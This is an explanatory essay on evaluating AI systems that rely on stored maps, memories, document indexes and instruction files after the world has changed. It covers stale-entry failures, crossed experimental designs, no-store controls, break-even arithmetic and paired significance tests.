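# Testing AI systems that rely on stored maps, memories and documents when the world has changed

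## What stored context is and how it goes out of date

Many AI systems work partly from stored context (the store, for short), which is information that people or the system itself prepared before a task and that the system consults during it. A self-driving car carries a map of the lanes ahead, a household robot keeps a record of where it last saw the furniture, and a chatbot that answers questions about company policy searches an index of the company's documents. The store saves the system from surveying the road or rereading the archive every time. It also often supplies information that the system could not find out during the task, but it describes the world as it was when the information was recorded.

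A stored item is stale if it was true when it was stored but is false now. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) defines this formally for documents. Each document has a period of validity, I. The document applies at time t if t falls inside I, and it is stale once t has passed the end of I. A document can therefore go stale without any change to its text. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades, and legal guides that explained the rule correctly went stale that day. Ahmed and colleagues found official sources that give the date when the old guidance lapsed for 50 such reversals, so they could show a language model the same text at a date before the change and at a date after it.

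A stale item was correct when it was stored, so checking it then cannot prevent it from going stale. Often the store also contains the newer statement, which makes the older one a superseded version.

### The kinds of store

| Store | What it holds | When it comes into being | Live evidence during the task | Usual means of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road map | Lane lines, signs and traffic lights, placed to within 10–20 cm | Before the trip, from the data of survey vehicles | Cameras, radar, lidar (ranging by laser) | A new survey, or reports from ordinary cars |
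| Indoor scene map | Objects and their positions, free floor space, images | During the robot's earlier tasks in the building | Colour and depth cameras | Merging new views into old ones, revising an entry, or clearing the map |
| Document index | Passages of text in searchable form | When an operator loads the documents | The question, and today's date if the operator supplies it | Replacing documents and indexing again |
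| Agent memory | Facts and remarks from earlier sessions | Continuously, as sessions go on | The latest message, results from tools | Overwriting the old statement or marking it invalid |
| Instruction file | Commands, file locations and conventions of a software project | When a developer or a coding agent writes it | The current code, the output of tests | An edit to the file |
| Learned world model | Network weights that predict what follows each action | During training | Sensor readings, and the actual outcome of each action | Further training |

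Parts of the same stored context can go out of date at very different speeds. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) groups road map data by how quickly it changes. The positions of cars and pedestrians change within seconds, fallen trees and illegally parked vehicles within minutes, and roadworks and lane closures within hours. Lanes, signals and the shape of the road change over days or longer. A map made before the trip consists mostly of this slowest layer, but even there small changes happen every day in unpredictable places. Survey fleets cost too much to run often enough to keep up with these changes. Ordinary cars could report changes far more often, but their sensors are less accurate, so whoever maintains the map has to decide which reports to believe.

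According to the same survey, cars carry such maps because they cover areas onboard sensors do not reach, such as the road more than 200 metres ahead or round a corner. The store is therefore most useful where live evidence (whatever the system can observe during the task) is scarcest, but a stale entry can also go unnoticed longest there.

Indoor robots have the same difficulty in a smaller space. *EvoNav-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates homes in which objects may move between one search task and the next. The changes happen out of the robot's sight and nobody tells it about them, so it can only find out from what its cameras show during later searches. The evidence that an agent's memory is out of date may be even less direct. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once told an assistant about cycling to work every day and, months later,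 mentions breaking a leg at basketball. The second message doesn't mention a bicycle, but it should change the assistant's next suggestion for the commute. Instruction files go out of date when someone renames a function or moves a directory without updating the file that describes the project.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Document indexes and many agent memories both use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the basic form. A retriever selects the few stored items that look most relevant to the question. A reader, which is a language model, then writes an answer from the question and those items.

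Most retrievers compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Lewis and colleagues cut the Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed an embedding d(z) for each passage z. For a question x with embedding q(x), the retriever gives each passage a probability proportional to exp(d(z) · q(x)), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The top few passages go to the reader. The formula has no term for the date, so a passage's date affects its probability only if it happens to affect the embedding.

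Lewis and colleagues also ran an early test of a stale index, though they meant it to show how easily one can update such a system by replacing its index. They listed 82 national leadership positions whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. With the 2018 index, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the 2016 index and the same network weights, it named 4% of them.

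A memory that grows over time is harder to keep current than an index that is swapped whole, because it tends to hold both the old and new versions of a fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who rode for one team and later for another. Both statements name Sagan, and so does the question of which team he rides for now, so similarity gives the retriever no reason to prefer either one. On 468 real facts that had changed in this way, ranking by embedding similarity put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions, about the same as chance.

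Similarity is also a poor guide for catching the problem earlier, when a system stores a new statement that contradicts an old one. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compared pairs of statements on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Contradictions of a stored fact averaged 0.81 and restatements averaged 0.80. The sample was small (22 contradictions and 32 restatements), and Yadav develops a memory product that uses a different method, but the explanation is convincing. Changing "port 8000" to "port 8080" is a smaller edit than rewording the sentence.

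### Faithful to the source and still wrong

Suppose a company moved its office from Mill Street to Harbour Road in March, but its assistant's index still holds the contact page from January. When a visitor asks for the address, the retriever and the reader both work as designed. The retriever finds the contact page and the reader copies the address correctly, so the visitor goes to an empty building on Mill Street.

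A common way of checking RAG systems would give this answer full marks. *Ragas* (2023), a method for scoring such systems automatically, defines an answer as faithful if its claims can be inferred from the retrieved text. A language model splits the answer into statements and checks whether the text supports each one. On this kind of question, the check rewards the wrong behaviour. "Mill Street" passes, but an assistant that had learned of the move some other way and answered "Harbour Road" would fail, because the January page does not support that address.

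Other versions of the measure have the same weakness in a different form. The evaluation tool DeepEval looks for claims that contradict the supplied text, so an answer can score well when there is no text to contradict. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a faithfulness score of 0.978 when the model received no text, compared with 0.893 to 0.902 when it used retrieval. Measuring faithfulness is useful for catching invented claims, but it cannot detect stale information because it compares the answer with the store, not with the world. To detect staleness, the tester needs a separate record of what is true now.

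### Two kinds of distribution shift

This problem is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions under which developers built or tested a system and those it now faces. Let x be what the system receives and y the right response. Their joint probability is p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), and either factor can change.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not, so the inputs look different but the right answer for any given input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so a better classifier would label it correctly.

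Concept shift occurs when p(y | x) changes, so that the same input calls for a different answer. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes it as a move from p(x) p(y | x) to p(x) q(y | x). Staleness is mainly concept shift. The visitor's question and the January page are word for word what they were in January, but the right answer has changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest type for any learned model, because nothing can be robust against arbitrary changes in how answers depend on inputs. The model therefore has to be told about the change.

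A system given just the question and the old page can answer correctly only by luck or prior knowledge, and the tester learns little from its failure except how old the page is. If the test also supplies today's date, a notice about the move or a photograph of the empty building, the input is no longer the same as in January. The system then has evidence to reason from, and the tester can assess its judgement.

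Real changes often make the stored context out of date and the live input unfamiliar at the same time. Roadworks, for example, make the lane on a car's map wrong and also fill the camera image with cones and barriers that may have been rare in the training data. If the car drives badly there, it may have relied on the old lane or misread the unfamiliar scene, and testers can't tell which from a test that changes both together.

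### Stale stores and outdated weights

A language model also stores knowledge in its weights, the numerical values set by training. This knowledge goes out of date, and retrieving documents is a standard remedy. But document collections accumulate outdated pages too, as *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out. In its experiments, models that retrieved nothing tended to respond that they did not know, whereas models that retrieved outdated passages were prone to confident wrong answers.

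A model's weights can be out of date while its store is current, which is the case retrieval is meant for, but the store can also be out of date when the weights are not. Ahmed and colleagues isolated the second case by counting only questions that a model answered correctly without any document. When they added an outdated document, without telling the model to trust it, the Llama model lost 30% of its correct answers and the Qwen model lost 37%. A benchmark that tests only whether a model's own knowledge is current would miss all of these errors.

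The repairs also differ. An operator can delete a page from an index in a minute. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) notes that adding or revising a fact in knowledge compressed into network weights means retraining or rebuilding that part of the system.

A learned world model falls between stored context and a language model's general knowledge. It predicts what will happen after each possible action, and a planner consults it much as a driver consults a map. But its contents are weights, so nobody can correct a single entry, such as the one for a blocked door. Software can, however, compare its predictions with the outcome of each action the system takes, which is an advantage over a language model's general knowledge. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes how such predictions go wrong in traffic signal control. Once the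 pattern of traffic has changed, the same number of vehicles in each lane may lead to a very different next few minutes. The change would show only in those minutes, not in a single snapshot of the junction.

### Three responses to a stale item

A system that encounters a stale item can follow it, notice that it conflicts with live evidence and correct it, or distrust the whole store and work without it. In the office example, following means sending the visitor to Mill Street, correcting means reading the notice on the door and updating the address, and distrusting means discarding the whole contact list because one entry was wrong.

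Wang and colleagues compared simple robot strategies that come close to these three. Frontier-Update keeps every stored object position but rebuilds its map of free floor space when the camera contradicts it. Fail-then-Update goes to the stored position, looks, and revises the entry if the object has gone. Stage-Reset wipes the map before each new search. With object recognition supplied by the simulator, Frontier-Update and Stage-Reset had similar overall success rates, at 61.1% and 61.9%. Frontier-Update did worse than Stage-Reset when the target had moved (54.1% against 60.6%) and better when it had not (65.1% against 61.4%). The whole evaluation had only 365 searches, so these differences could be partly chance, but they are in the expected direction.

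A further experiment shows more clearly how a test can mislead. The robots looked for the same object in an unchanged home and in a changed one. Stage-Reset lost only 2.2% in success rate, while the strategies that kept object positions lost much more. Judged by the size of the drop, Stage-Reset was the most robust. Yet in the unchanged home it did worse than every method that kept object positions, including Fail-then-Update. Stale information didn't affect Stage-Reset because it used no stored information, so it gained nothing from having a map. A system that reliably corrects its stored information is much more useful. It can also work with older information, which affects how often the store needs to be refreshed.

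Language models are harder to test because they can decline to answer. Declining may be a sensible response to stored context that could be out of date, but it can also hide that a system would use the stale item if it had to answer. Yadav found that a plain RAG system, when asked about configuration values that had changed, gave the old value 5% of the time when it could decline and 35% of the time when it had to answer.

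A system may also correct an outdated fact in one answer but still rely on it in another. For example, an assistant may agree, when asked directly, that a user with a broken leg no longer cycles to work, yet still include cycling in next week's commuting plan. Chao and colleagues therefore used separate questions to test whether systems recognized a change and whether they acted on it, and found that systems often retrieved the newer evidence without using it.

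## Choosing the runs to compare and the quantities to report

Suppose a delivery robot completes 80% of its tasks in an office building, but only 25% after the staff rearrange the furniture. The robot's old map may explain only part of this drop of 55 percentage points. The new layout may also have narrower passages, in which case the robot would have done somewhat worse even with a perfect map.

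In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) tested whether a language model trained on text up to September 2017 got worse at predicting articles from later months. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words that come next. Perplexity also depends on article length, which varies from month to month, so one model's scores over time were unreliable. They therefore trained a second model on the same amount of text, some of it from the test period, and tested both models on the same articles. Difficult articles cannot explain a gap between the models, because they raise the perplexity of both. The older model's perplexity was 6% to 16% higher, depending on the collection, and the gap grew with time.

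### The crossed design

The same reasoning applies to stored context. The tester prepares one store before the change and another after it, then runs the system with each store in both the old world and the new one. The tester also runs a no-store control, with the same system and tasks, in both worlds. For the robot, these six sets of runs might give the invented success rates below, which cover only tasks that the change affects, such as fetching something from a desk that has moved.

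| | Old layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Old map | 80% | 25% |
| New map | 30% | 75% |
| No map | 60% | 55% |

In the new layout, the robot scores 50 points higher with the new map than with the old one, and this difference measures the harm done by the outdated map. It scores 30 points higher with no map than with the old one, so on these tasks it would do better to discard the old map. Only 5 points of the original drop come from the change in layout itself, since the robot's score falls from 80% to 75% with a matching map and from 60% to 55% without a map.

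Testing the new map in the old layout shows whether the new map is better for reasons other than being up to date, even though nobody would use it that way in practice. If the second survey had been more thorough, the new map might have scored well in both layouts, and some of the 50 points would be due to the better survey. A score of 30% in the old layout makes that unlikely. This run is easy to do in a simulator or a document archive. On a public road, the tester can't restore last year's lanes, so they have to replay recordings or skip the run.

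Published tests often fill in only part of this table. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a recurring competition for search systems. In one scenario, each system trains once on a snapshot of a collection and then searches later ones, which covers only the old-map row. *LENS* (2026) comes closer to separating the causes. Two systems that reused an index after the document collection had grown lost 28.0 and 28.8 points of accuracy. Two others that search the raw documents without an index changed by +0.8 and −2.4 points, so the larger collection was probably not much harder in itself. Testing the first two systems with a rebuilt index would have been a closer comparison. The old index was also incomplete rather than false, and a system may handle a missing document quite differently from a wrong one.

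The tester also has to check that the change affects the test items. *Still Fresh?* (2026) took questions that programmers had asked in 2023 and 2024 about LangChain, a software library, and checked whether the 2025 documentation still supported the answers. Only one of the key facts in those answers was no longer supported. A system using an old index would probably do well on these questions even if the rest of the documentation had changed a lot.

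Sometimes a tester has only records from real use and can't rerun anything. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a statistical substitute. Let P be the old conditions and Q the new ones, let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the average error on input x under each, and let S be a distribution of inputs that are common in both. The rise in average error is then

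E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The middle term, E_S[R_Q − R_P], compares the same inputs under old and new conditions, so the effect of a stale store would appear there. The first term measures a shift towards familiar but harder inputs, and the last measures errors on inputs that were rare or absent before. This method is weaker than a crossed experiment because other changes, such as in users' behaviour, also affect the middle term, but it is better than a single before-and-after figure.

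### The no-store control

A system can often answer correctly without its store, and the control run measures how often. Murshed asked two language models about facts that had changed in the real world, without giving them any stored statements, and they answered 8.8% and 24.4% correctly. In a *LENS* test of 150 Wikipedia questions, a model with no documents scored 38.7%, and a system that could search Wikipedia scored 43.3%. The difference is only seven answers, so a tester who saw only the second score would greatly overestimate how much the search helped.

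The control needs separate scores for changed and unchanged items, because an overall score can hide a large difference between them. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 100 questions about a list of numbered statements in which later statements replace earlier ones. Many of the statements deliberately contradict real-world knowledge. Without the list, the model scored 19% overall, but it correctly answered 19 of the 26 questions whose facts had never been replaced and none of the other 74.

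A store may also add nothing even when it is current. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) took two programming tasks that coding agents had narrowly failed and reran them 36 times, with and without the project's real instruction file. The file never turned a failure into a pass. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites an evaluation from ETH Zurich in which such files tended to lower task success while raising computing costs by more than 20%. Two tasks are very few, and instruction files may help in ways that a pass rate misses, but these results are a reason not to assume that a store helps.

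Removing a store from a language model's prompt also shortens the prompt, which can affect the answer. Poikarayil and colleagues kept the length equal in their main experiment by always supplying four statements. One prompt had the current statement and three unrelated ones, and the other replaced an unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact. Any difference between the two results comes from the content of that one statement.

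*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) adds two useful comparisons. The paper is about precomputed memory, a language model's saved internal reading of a text, which the model can reuse without reading the text again. One comparison gives the model the full current text, to show how well it could do with perfect information. The other never updates the memory, and it showed that thirteen successive updates by the method that needed the least computation gave no measurable improvement.

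### When a stale store stops paying

An operator usually can't choose between a perfect store and a stale one. The choice is whether to go on using a store in which some entries have gone out of date. Let g be the number of points that the store gains over the no-store control on unchanged cases, and h the number it loses against the control on changed ones. If a share s of cases has changed, the average advantage of using the store is

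(1 − s)g − sh = g − s(g + h).

This is positive when s is below g/(g + h), the break-even share. With g = 20, the map's gain before the change, and h = 30, the robot's break-even share is 20/50, or 40%. At that point the map gains 0.6 × 20 = 12 points on unchanged tasks and loses 0.4 × 30 = 12 on changed ones.

The loss h is measured relative to having no map (30 points), not relative to having a new one (50 points). Using 50 would put the break-even share at 29% and lead the operator to discard a map that still helped. It is also better to measure g after the change, on tasks that the change did not affect, if there are enough of them.

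Some tests can't supply h. Shepard's tests of corrections kept only questions that the model answered correctly from the corrected text and wrongly from the stale one. Shepard calls accuracy on these questions a rescue rate, the share of certain failures that a method repairs. Selecting questions this way is sensible for comparing repairs, but it fixes the stale score at zero in advance, so the tests can't measure how often a stale store does harm.

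The formula assumes that the harm in one case does not depend on how many others have changed. This is doubtful for a robot that gets lost after one wrong turn and then fails its next three tasks. The formula also assumes that the system does not notice when its stored information is out of date. If the robot recognizes half of the changed cases and does as well on them as it would without a map, h falls to 15 and the break-even share rises to 20/35, or 57%. False alarms would reduce g and lower the break-even share again.

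The share s is a share of tasks, not of entries in the store, and the two shares can differ widely. If 5% of entries are stale, a task that depends on ten independent entries has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of meeting at least one stale entry. Benchmarks also deliberately increase s. When Wang and colleagues chose the next object for their simulated robots to find, they gave nine times the usual weight to a room that had just changed. As a result, 37.9% of the target objects had moved, compared with only 10–20% of all objects in the median home. An operator should get g and h from the benchmark and s from the building where the robot will work.

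This calculation counts all errors equally, which is often its least realistic assumption. Suppose that 10 of the 30 extra failures per 100 changed tasks are collisions, and that each collision counts as five ordinary failures. The loss is then 20 + 10 × 5 = 70, and the break-even share drops from 40% to 20/90, or 22%. Accuracy can also leave out some of the damage. Suppose that on another 10 of the 100 changed tasks, the robot has a collision when it uses the map but would have stopped and asked for help without it. It fails these tasks either way, so h is still 30, but the loss rises by 10 × (5 − 1) = 40 to 110, and the break-even share falls to 20/130, or 15%.

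With small samples the result is also quite uncertain. If g could be anywhere from 15 to 25 and h from 25 to 35, the break-even share could be between 30% and 50%, so reporting it to the nearest percent makes little sense.

### Outcomes to score separately

Some errors are more serious than others, so a test needs to record more than whether each answer is right or wrong. In the earlier example, a company has moved from Mill Street to Harbour Road, and a visitor asks its assistant for the address.

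| Outcome | Example | What it tells the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Current answer | "Harbour Road" | The visitor arrives at the right place |
| Stale answer | "Mill Street" | The system followed the outdated entry |
| Miss | Another company's address | The system failed to find the right fact, old or new |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | The system avoided an error but gave no help |
| Conflict reported | "The contact page and a newer notice disagree" | The system noticed the problem, whatever it then did |
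| Score on unchanged items | The phone number, which stayed the same | Whether caution about old entries costs correct answers |

A test should record both the system's answer and whether it reported a conflict, because a system can report a conflict and still follow the outdated source. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found that the coding agent Claude Code pointed out in 79 of 80 runs that the instruction file disagreed with the project's code. In those runs, 86.2% of its choices still followed the file.

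How often a model abstains can depend heavily on the prompt. Poikarayil and colleagues first tried a prompt that encouraged the model to answer "unknown". With the current and outdated statements both present, it gave 9 current answers, 27 stale ones and 38 unknowns on the 74 questions about replaced facts. The model also answered "unknown" 34 times when the outdated statement was absent and nothing contradicted the right answer, so most of the unknowns probably came from the prompt rather than the conflicting statements. With their final prompt, which asked for the shortest possible answer and did not suggest "unknown", the same model gave 41 stale answers out of 74. Because the results can differ this much, it's worth running a test both with and without a prompt that encourages "unknown".

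Answers that name both the old and the new value, which Murshed calls hedged, need a separate scoring rule. Automatic scoring can also fail when one value contains the other or when an answer uses a synonym. Poikarayil and colleagues found that their scorer accepted the outdated "rugby union" because it contained the current answer, "rugby", and rejected "goalie" where the expected answer was "goaltender". Because of such errors, a person should read a sample of the answers.

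### The cost of recovery and the time it takes

A robot that drives to a chair's old position, finds nothing and then searches the room may still succeed, so it can have the same success rate as a robot that went straight to the chair. Wang and colleagues therefore also report success weighted by path length. A successful search scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken, and a failed search scores zero. If the chair is 10 metres away and the detour makes the trip 25 metres, the score is 40%. The strategy that kept stored object positions and the one that wiped its map before every search had almost the same success rate, but the first scored 48.8% when weighted by path length and the second scored 45.1%.

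The measure includes all wandering, whether or not a stale entry caused it. To find how much recovery adds to a run, the tester should compare the old-map runs with new-map runs of the same tasks and count the extra distance, time or money. For software agents, Xu and Wu recorded the number of tool calls, the running time, whether the agent had rewritten existing code and whether the project's original tests still passed. The tester should also count damage to existing code, because somebody has to undo it.

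The fairest point from which to measure recovery time is when evidence against the stored entry first becomes available, since the system could not have detected the change before then. The measurement ends when the system starts to act consistently on the current state of the world. For a learned world model, the natural unit is the number of actions it has to observe before its predictions improve. Runs that never recover should stay in the results, for example as "not recovered after 200 steps". Otherwise, a system that recovers quickly in a tenth of its runs and never in the rest will look excellent.

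### Paired tests

Each task should appear under both conditions, because some tasks are much harder than others and a difference between two separate sets of tasks may reflect only their difficulty. The usual test for paired right-or-wrong results is McNemar's, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026), an evaluation of a Yiddish language model, explains the exact version clearly. The test leaves out tasks with the same result under both conditions, because they don't help show which condition is better. Let b be the number of tasks the system gets right only under the first condition, and c the number it gets right only under the second. If the conditions were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and b would follow a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability 0.5. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of a split at least as uneven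 as the observed one, in either direction.

Suppose the robot tries the same 20 tasks with the new map and the old one. Six tasks succeed only with the new map, none succeed only with the old map, and the other 14 come out the same. If each of the six disagreements were equally likely to favor either map, the probability that all six would favor the same one is 2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.031. With five disagreements it would be 0.063, so at least six are needed to get below the customary 0.05. Seven against none, which Poikarayil and colleagues found in a pilot with ten questions, gives 0.016, but one more task that succeeded only with the old map would raise that to 0.070.

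The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. If one run succeeds on six tasks that the other fails, and the reverse never happens, the p-value is 0.031 whether the test had 20 tasks or 1,000. The difference in success rate is 30 percentage points in the first case and 0.6 in the second. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore reports an interval for the difference next to the test. It calculates the p-value exactly when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and approximates it otherwise. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) does not run the test with fewer than five disagreements. Even a significant result can rest on a handful of questions, as *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) warns, so it makes sense to read those questions.

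Six cells allow fifteen pairwise comparisons, and one may well have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, so the tester should choose the important comparisons in advance. Murshed wrote four comparisons into the code before running it on the test questions, and corrected the p-values for the number of comparisons.

### Trials that share a history or a scene

McNemar's test treats every disagreement as an independent coin toss. If the robot's six failures all happened in one building because someone had moved a cupboard in front of the kitchen door, they should count as a single toss, which gives a p-value of 1.

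The same problem is harder to see in language tests. Poikarayil and colleagues based all 100 questions in their main test on the same list of 455 statements, and they accept that their p-values apply to that list and not to agent memories in general. When a robot keeps its map between searches, a mistake in one search may also corrupt the map for the next. Wang and colleagues ran 365 searches in only 90 homes, about four per home. If results within a home had a correlation of 0.3, the usual correction would divide 365 by 1 + 3 × 0.3, leaving the equivalent of roughly 190 independent searches.

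One way to account for related results is to resample whole groups. Xu and Wu had 720 coding choices in each condition, but these came from only 40 projects, and both agents attempted each project twice. To get an interval, they drew 40 projects at random with replacement, kept all the choices from each project together, and recalculated the result, repeating this 2,000 times. Treating the 720 choices as independent would probably have made the interval too narrow.

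Repeating a run does not add a new case either. A model with no randomness in its output will give the same answer again, which is why Shepard repeated experiments with fresh questions. If the output does vary, repeats show how consistent the system is on that task, but not how it would do in another building. Money for a hundred more runs is usually better spent on new scenes than on more runs in the old ones.

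## Building the change that the test will apply

For the crossed comparison, a tester needs two states of the world and has to know exactly how they differ. The easiest way to get them is to edit the old state, but invented changes may be unlike those the system will meet in use. Real changes avoid that problem, but there are fewer of them, and several things often change at once.

### Recorded, replayed and invented changes

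Software registries and changelogs list real changes with their dates. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 107 of these changes to test monitors for agent skills. A skill is a saved procedure that a software agent reuses, such as the steps for deploying a web service. The researchers also had a language model propose changes that would break 49 existing skills. A second model checked the 422 proposals, and the researchers checked those on which the models disagreed. After these checks, 174 proposals remained.

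A simple program that looks for patterns such as web addresses and version numbers caught 78% of the recorded changes but only 33% of the invented ones. The true figure may differ from 78%, because the recorded set covers five of the eight kinds of change in the invented set, and registries probably favor changes with a fixed format, such as new version numbers, which a pattern search finds easily.

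An archive lets the tester use changes that really happened. Wikidata dates many of its facts, code repositories keep every earlier version, and survey cars may record the same street twice. The tester can pair the old or new store with the old or new state of the world. But recordings don't change with the system's actions, so if the tested car brakes earlier than the survey car did, the recorded images no longer match its position. Code commits have a different drawback, which is that one commit may change many lines for unrelated reasons.

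Invented changes give the tester the most control and as many cases as they want. For example, researchers move objects in simulated houses or edit the lanes on a road map. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) simulates a company day by day. It generates hires, departures, price changes and transfers of software licences, and writes each event to a log that it never overwrites. It can then use the log to rebuild the company's databases and contracts as they stood on any date, and to work out the right answer to a question as of that date.

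This gives the tester two answer keys. Suppose a licence belonged to Ana until 10 May and has belonged to Ben since then. A system that last refreshed its data on 8 May might answer "Ana" on 20 May. Singh and colleagues count this as a freshness error because the answer was right when the system read the data. If the system answers "Carla", they count it as a reasoning error because that answer was never right.

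The weak point of a simulation like this is its assumed rates of change. Singh and colleagues took the rate of departures from national labor statistics, but they found no public source for licence transfers or price changes and set those rates by judgement. The simulation can show what happens if a tenth of the licences are transferred every month, but it can't show whether that many actually are. For most purposes, I am inclined to trust invented changes for the main comparison only if a smaller set of real changes ranks the systems in the same order.

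### Six properties of a change

A system may cope well with one kind of change and badly with another, so the tester should vary these properties deliberately.

| Property | Test item | Version to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| How much changes | Ten of the 200 numbers in a phone directory change, and the user asks for one that did not | A hundred of the 200 change |
| How local it is | The ten changed numbers all belong to the sales department, and the user asks for another sales number | The ten are spread over all departments |
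| Whether the system saw it happen | A robot watches someone carry the kettle out of the kitchen, and later has to fetch it | The robot is charging in another room at the time |
| Whether it affects the task | A software library has a new version, and the project's instruction file says to install the old one | The file mentions the old version only in a comment |
| Whether anyone states it | A message says that the canteen now closes at two, and the user asks where to eat at three | A message complains that the canteen was dark at half past two again |
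| Whether an old value returns | A shop moves from Mill Street to Harbour Road and back, and a customer asks for the address | The shop stays on Harbour Road |

A test should measure change by the number of stored entries that are now wrong, not by the number of events. The history that Singh and colleagues used has 56,370 events, but 54,000 of them record people using software. Their system reads those records live and never stores them, so at most 2,370 events could have made its stored data stale. Repeated changes to the same entry reduce the number of wrong entries further, because ten price changes to one product leave only one wrong price.

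In the second item, ten wrong sales numbers are a good reason to doubt the next one, even though it is right. A system does well if it gives the number and suggests checking it.

People need to check implied changes. A canteen that was dark once may have had a power cut, which is why the message includes the word "again". It's sensible to have several people read each item and to drop the items they disagree on.

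When an old value returns, Murshed scores only the value, regardless of which stored statement it came from. "Mill Street" is therefore correct even if the system found it in a record from before the shop's first move. The customer gets the right address, but the tester can't tell whether the system followed both moves or missed them. Asking where the shop was last winter would help. Test items in which an old value returns also catch a system that permanently rejects any value it has once marked as outdated.

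Six properties with two versions each make 2⁶ = 64 combinations, or 1,280 items at 20 per combination. Changing one property at a time from a base case takes only seven groups, or 140 items. This misses interactions between properties. For example, a robot might understand indirect evidence only about rooms it has recently visited. The tester can add the few combinations that seem likely to matter.

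### Unchanged facts and misleading evidence

If every question in a test concerns a fact that has changed, and a new message always gives the current value, a system can get a perfect score by ignoring its store and repeating the message. The table shows how three simple rules would score on a wider set of items.

| Rule | Fact changed, message correct | Fact unchanged, no message about it | Store correct, message misleading |
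|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the store | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Use only the message | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Use the message if there is one, otherwise the store | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Every fact in Murshed's benchmark has changed, and a simple rule that takes the newest statement containing the subject's full name ranks the current value first for 99.6% of the questions. When later statements use a short form of the name, the best rule of this kind does so for 63.0%.

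The unchanged cases should include some that look like changes. Fan and colleagues used 599 cases in which an alarm would be wrong: 49 identical copies, 300 with different formatting, and 250 in which a value had changed without affecting the procedure, such as a version number in a comment. Monitors that checked every address and version, whatever its purpose, had a false-alarm rate of 40%. The method that Fan and colleagues propose raised no false alarms, so the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate ends at 0.6%. With only the 49 identical copies, the interval would have ended at about 7%. *When Facts Change*, by Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, also includes stable facts in its benchmark of recent changes.

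In an example for the last column of the table, the company's index has correctly listed its address as Harbour Road since March. In June a colleague forwards the contact page from January, which gives Mill Street. A system that goes by the date of the message will treat Mill Street as the newer address and send the visitor to the wrong place. Murshed accepts that reranking by date depends on trustworthy timestamps. Sensors can mislead in a similar way, for instance when dirt on a robot's camera looks like an obstacle.

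These items are fair only if the system has enough information to work out the truth. The forwarded page should show its January date, or a notice of the move should be available. Otherwise the system has to guess, and the test penalizes it for trusting new messages, even though trusting them is usually sensible.

*NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on both answerable and unanswerable questions. A model can do well on the unanswerable ones by always declining to answer, so *NeoQA* combines the two accuracies, a and b, using the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is low when either accuracy is low. The same formula can combine accuracies on changed and unchanged facts. A system that scores 100% on one and 0% on the other then gets zero, instead of the 50% a simple average would give.

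It also makes sense to run simple rules through the test before testing any real system. Singh and colleagues found question templates whose right answer was always zero and replaced them. A program that always answers "zero" or "none" now scores 1.7%.

### Answers that the model already knows

A language model may have learned the new value in training, in which case an old page may do little harm. If it learned the old value instead, a stale answer may come from its training rather than the store. A tester can detect both problems with the closed-book control (the no-store control for a language model) by recording which value the model gives, not just whether it is right.

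*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two requirements for a question set. A model's accuracy should be low without documents and much higher with the correct documents. Three widely used sets did badly on the first requirement. GPT-5 answered 50%, 63% and 75% of their questions correctly without documents.

The SeedRG method replaces the names in existing questions, answers and documents with invented names of the same type. A question about the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band becomes one about the lead singer of Mellow Vibes Harmony, and the singer's nationality changes from Italian-Scottish to Galician-Welsh. The software checks that the chain of reasoning still has the same structure. It then asks a model the new question three times without documents, and tries other names if any answer is right.

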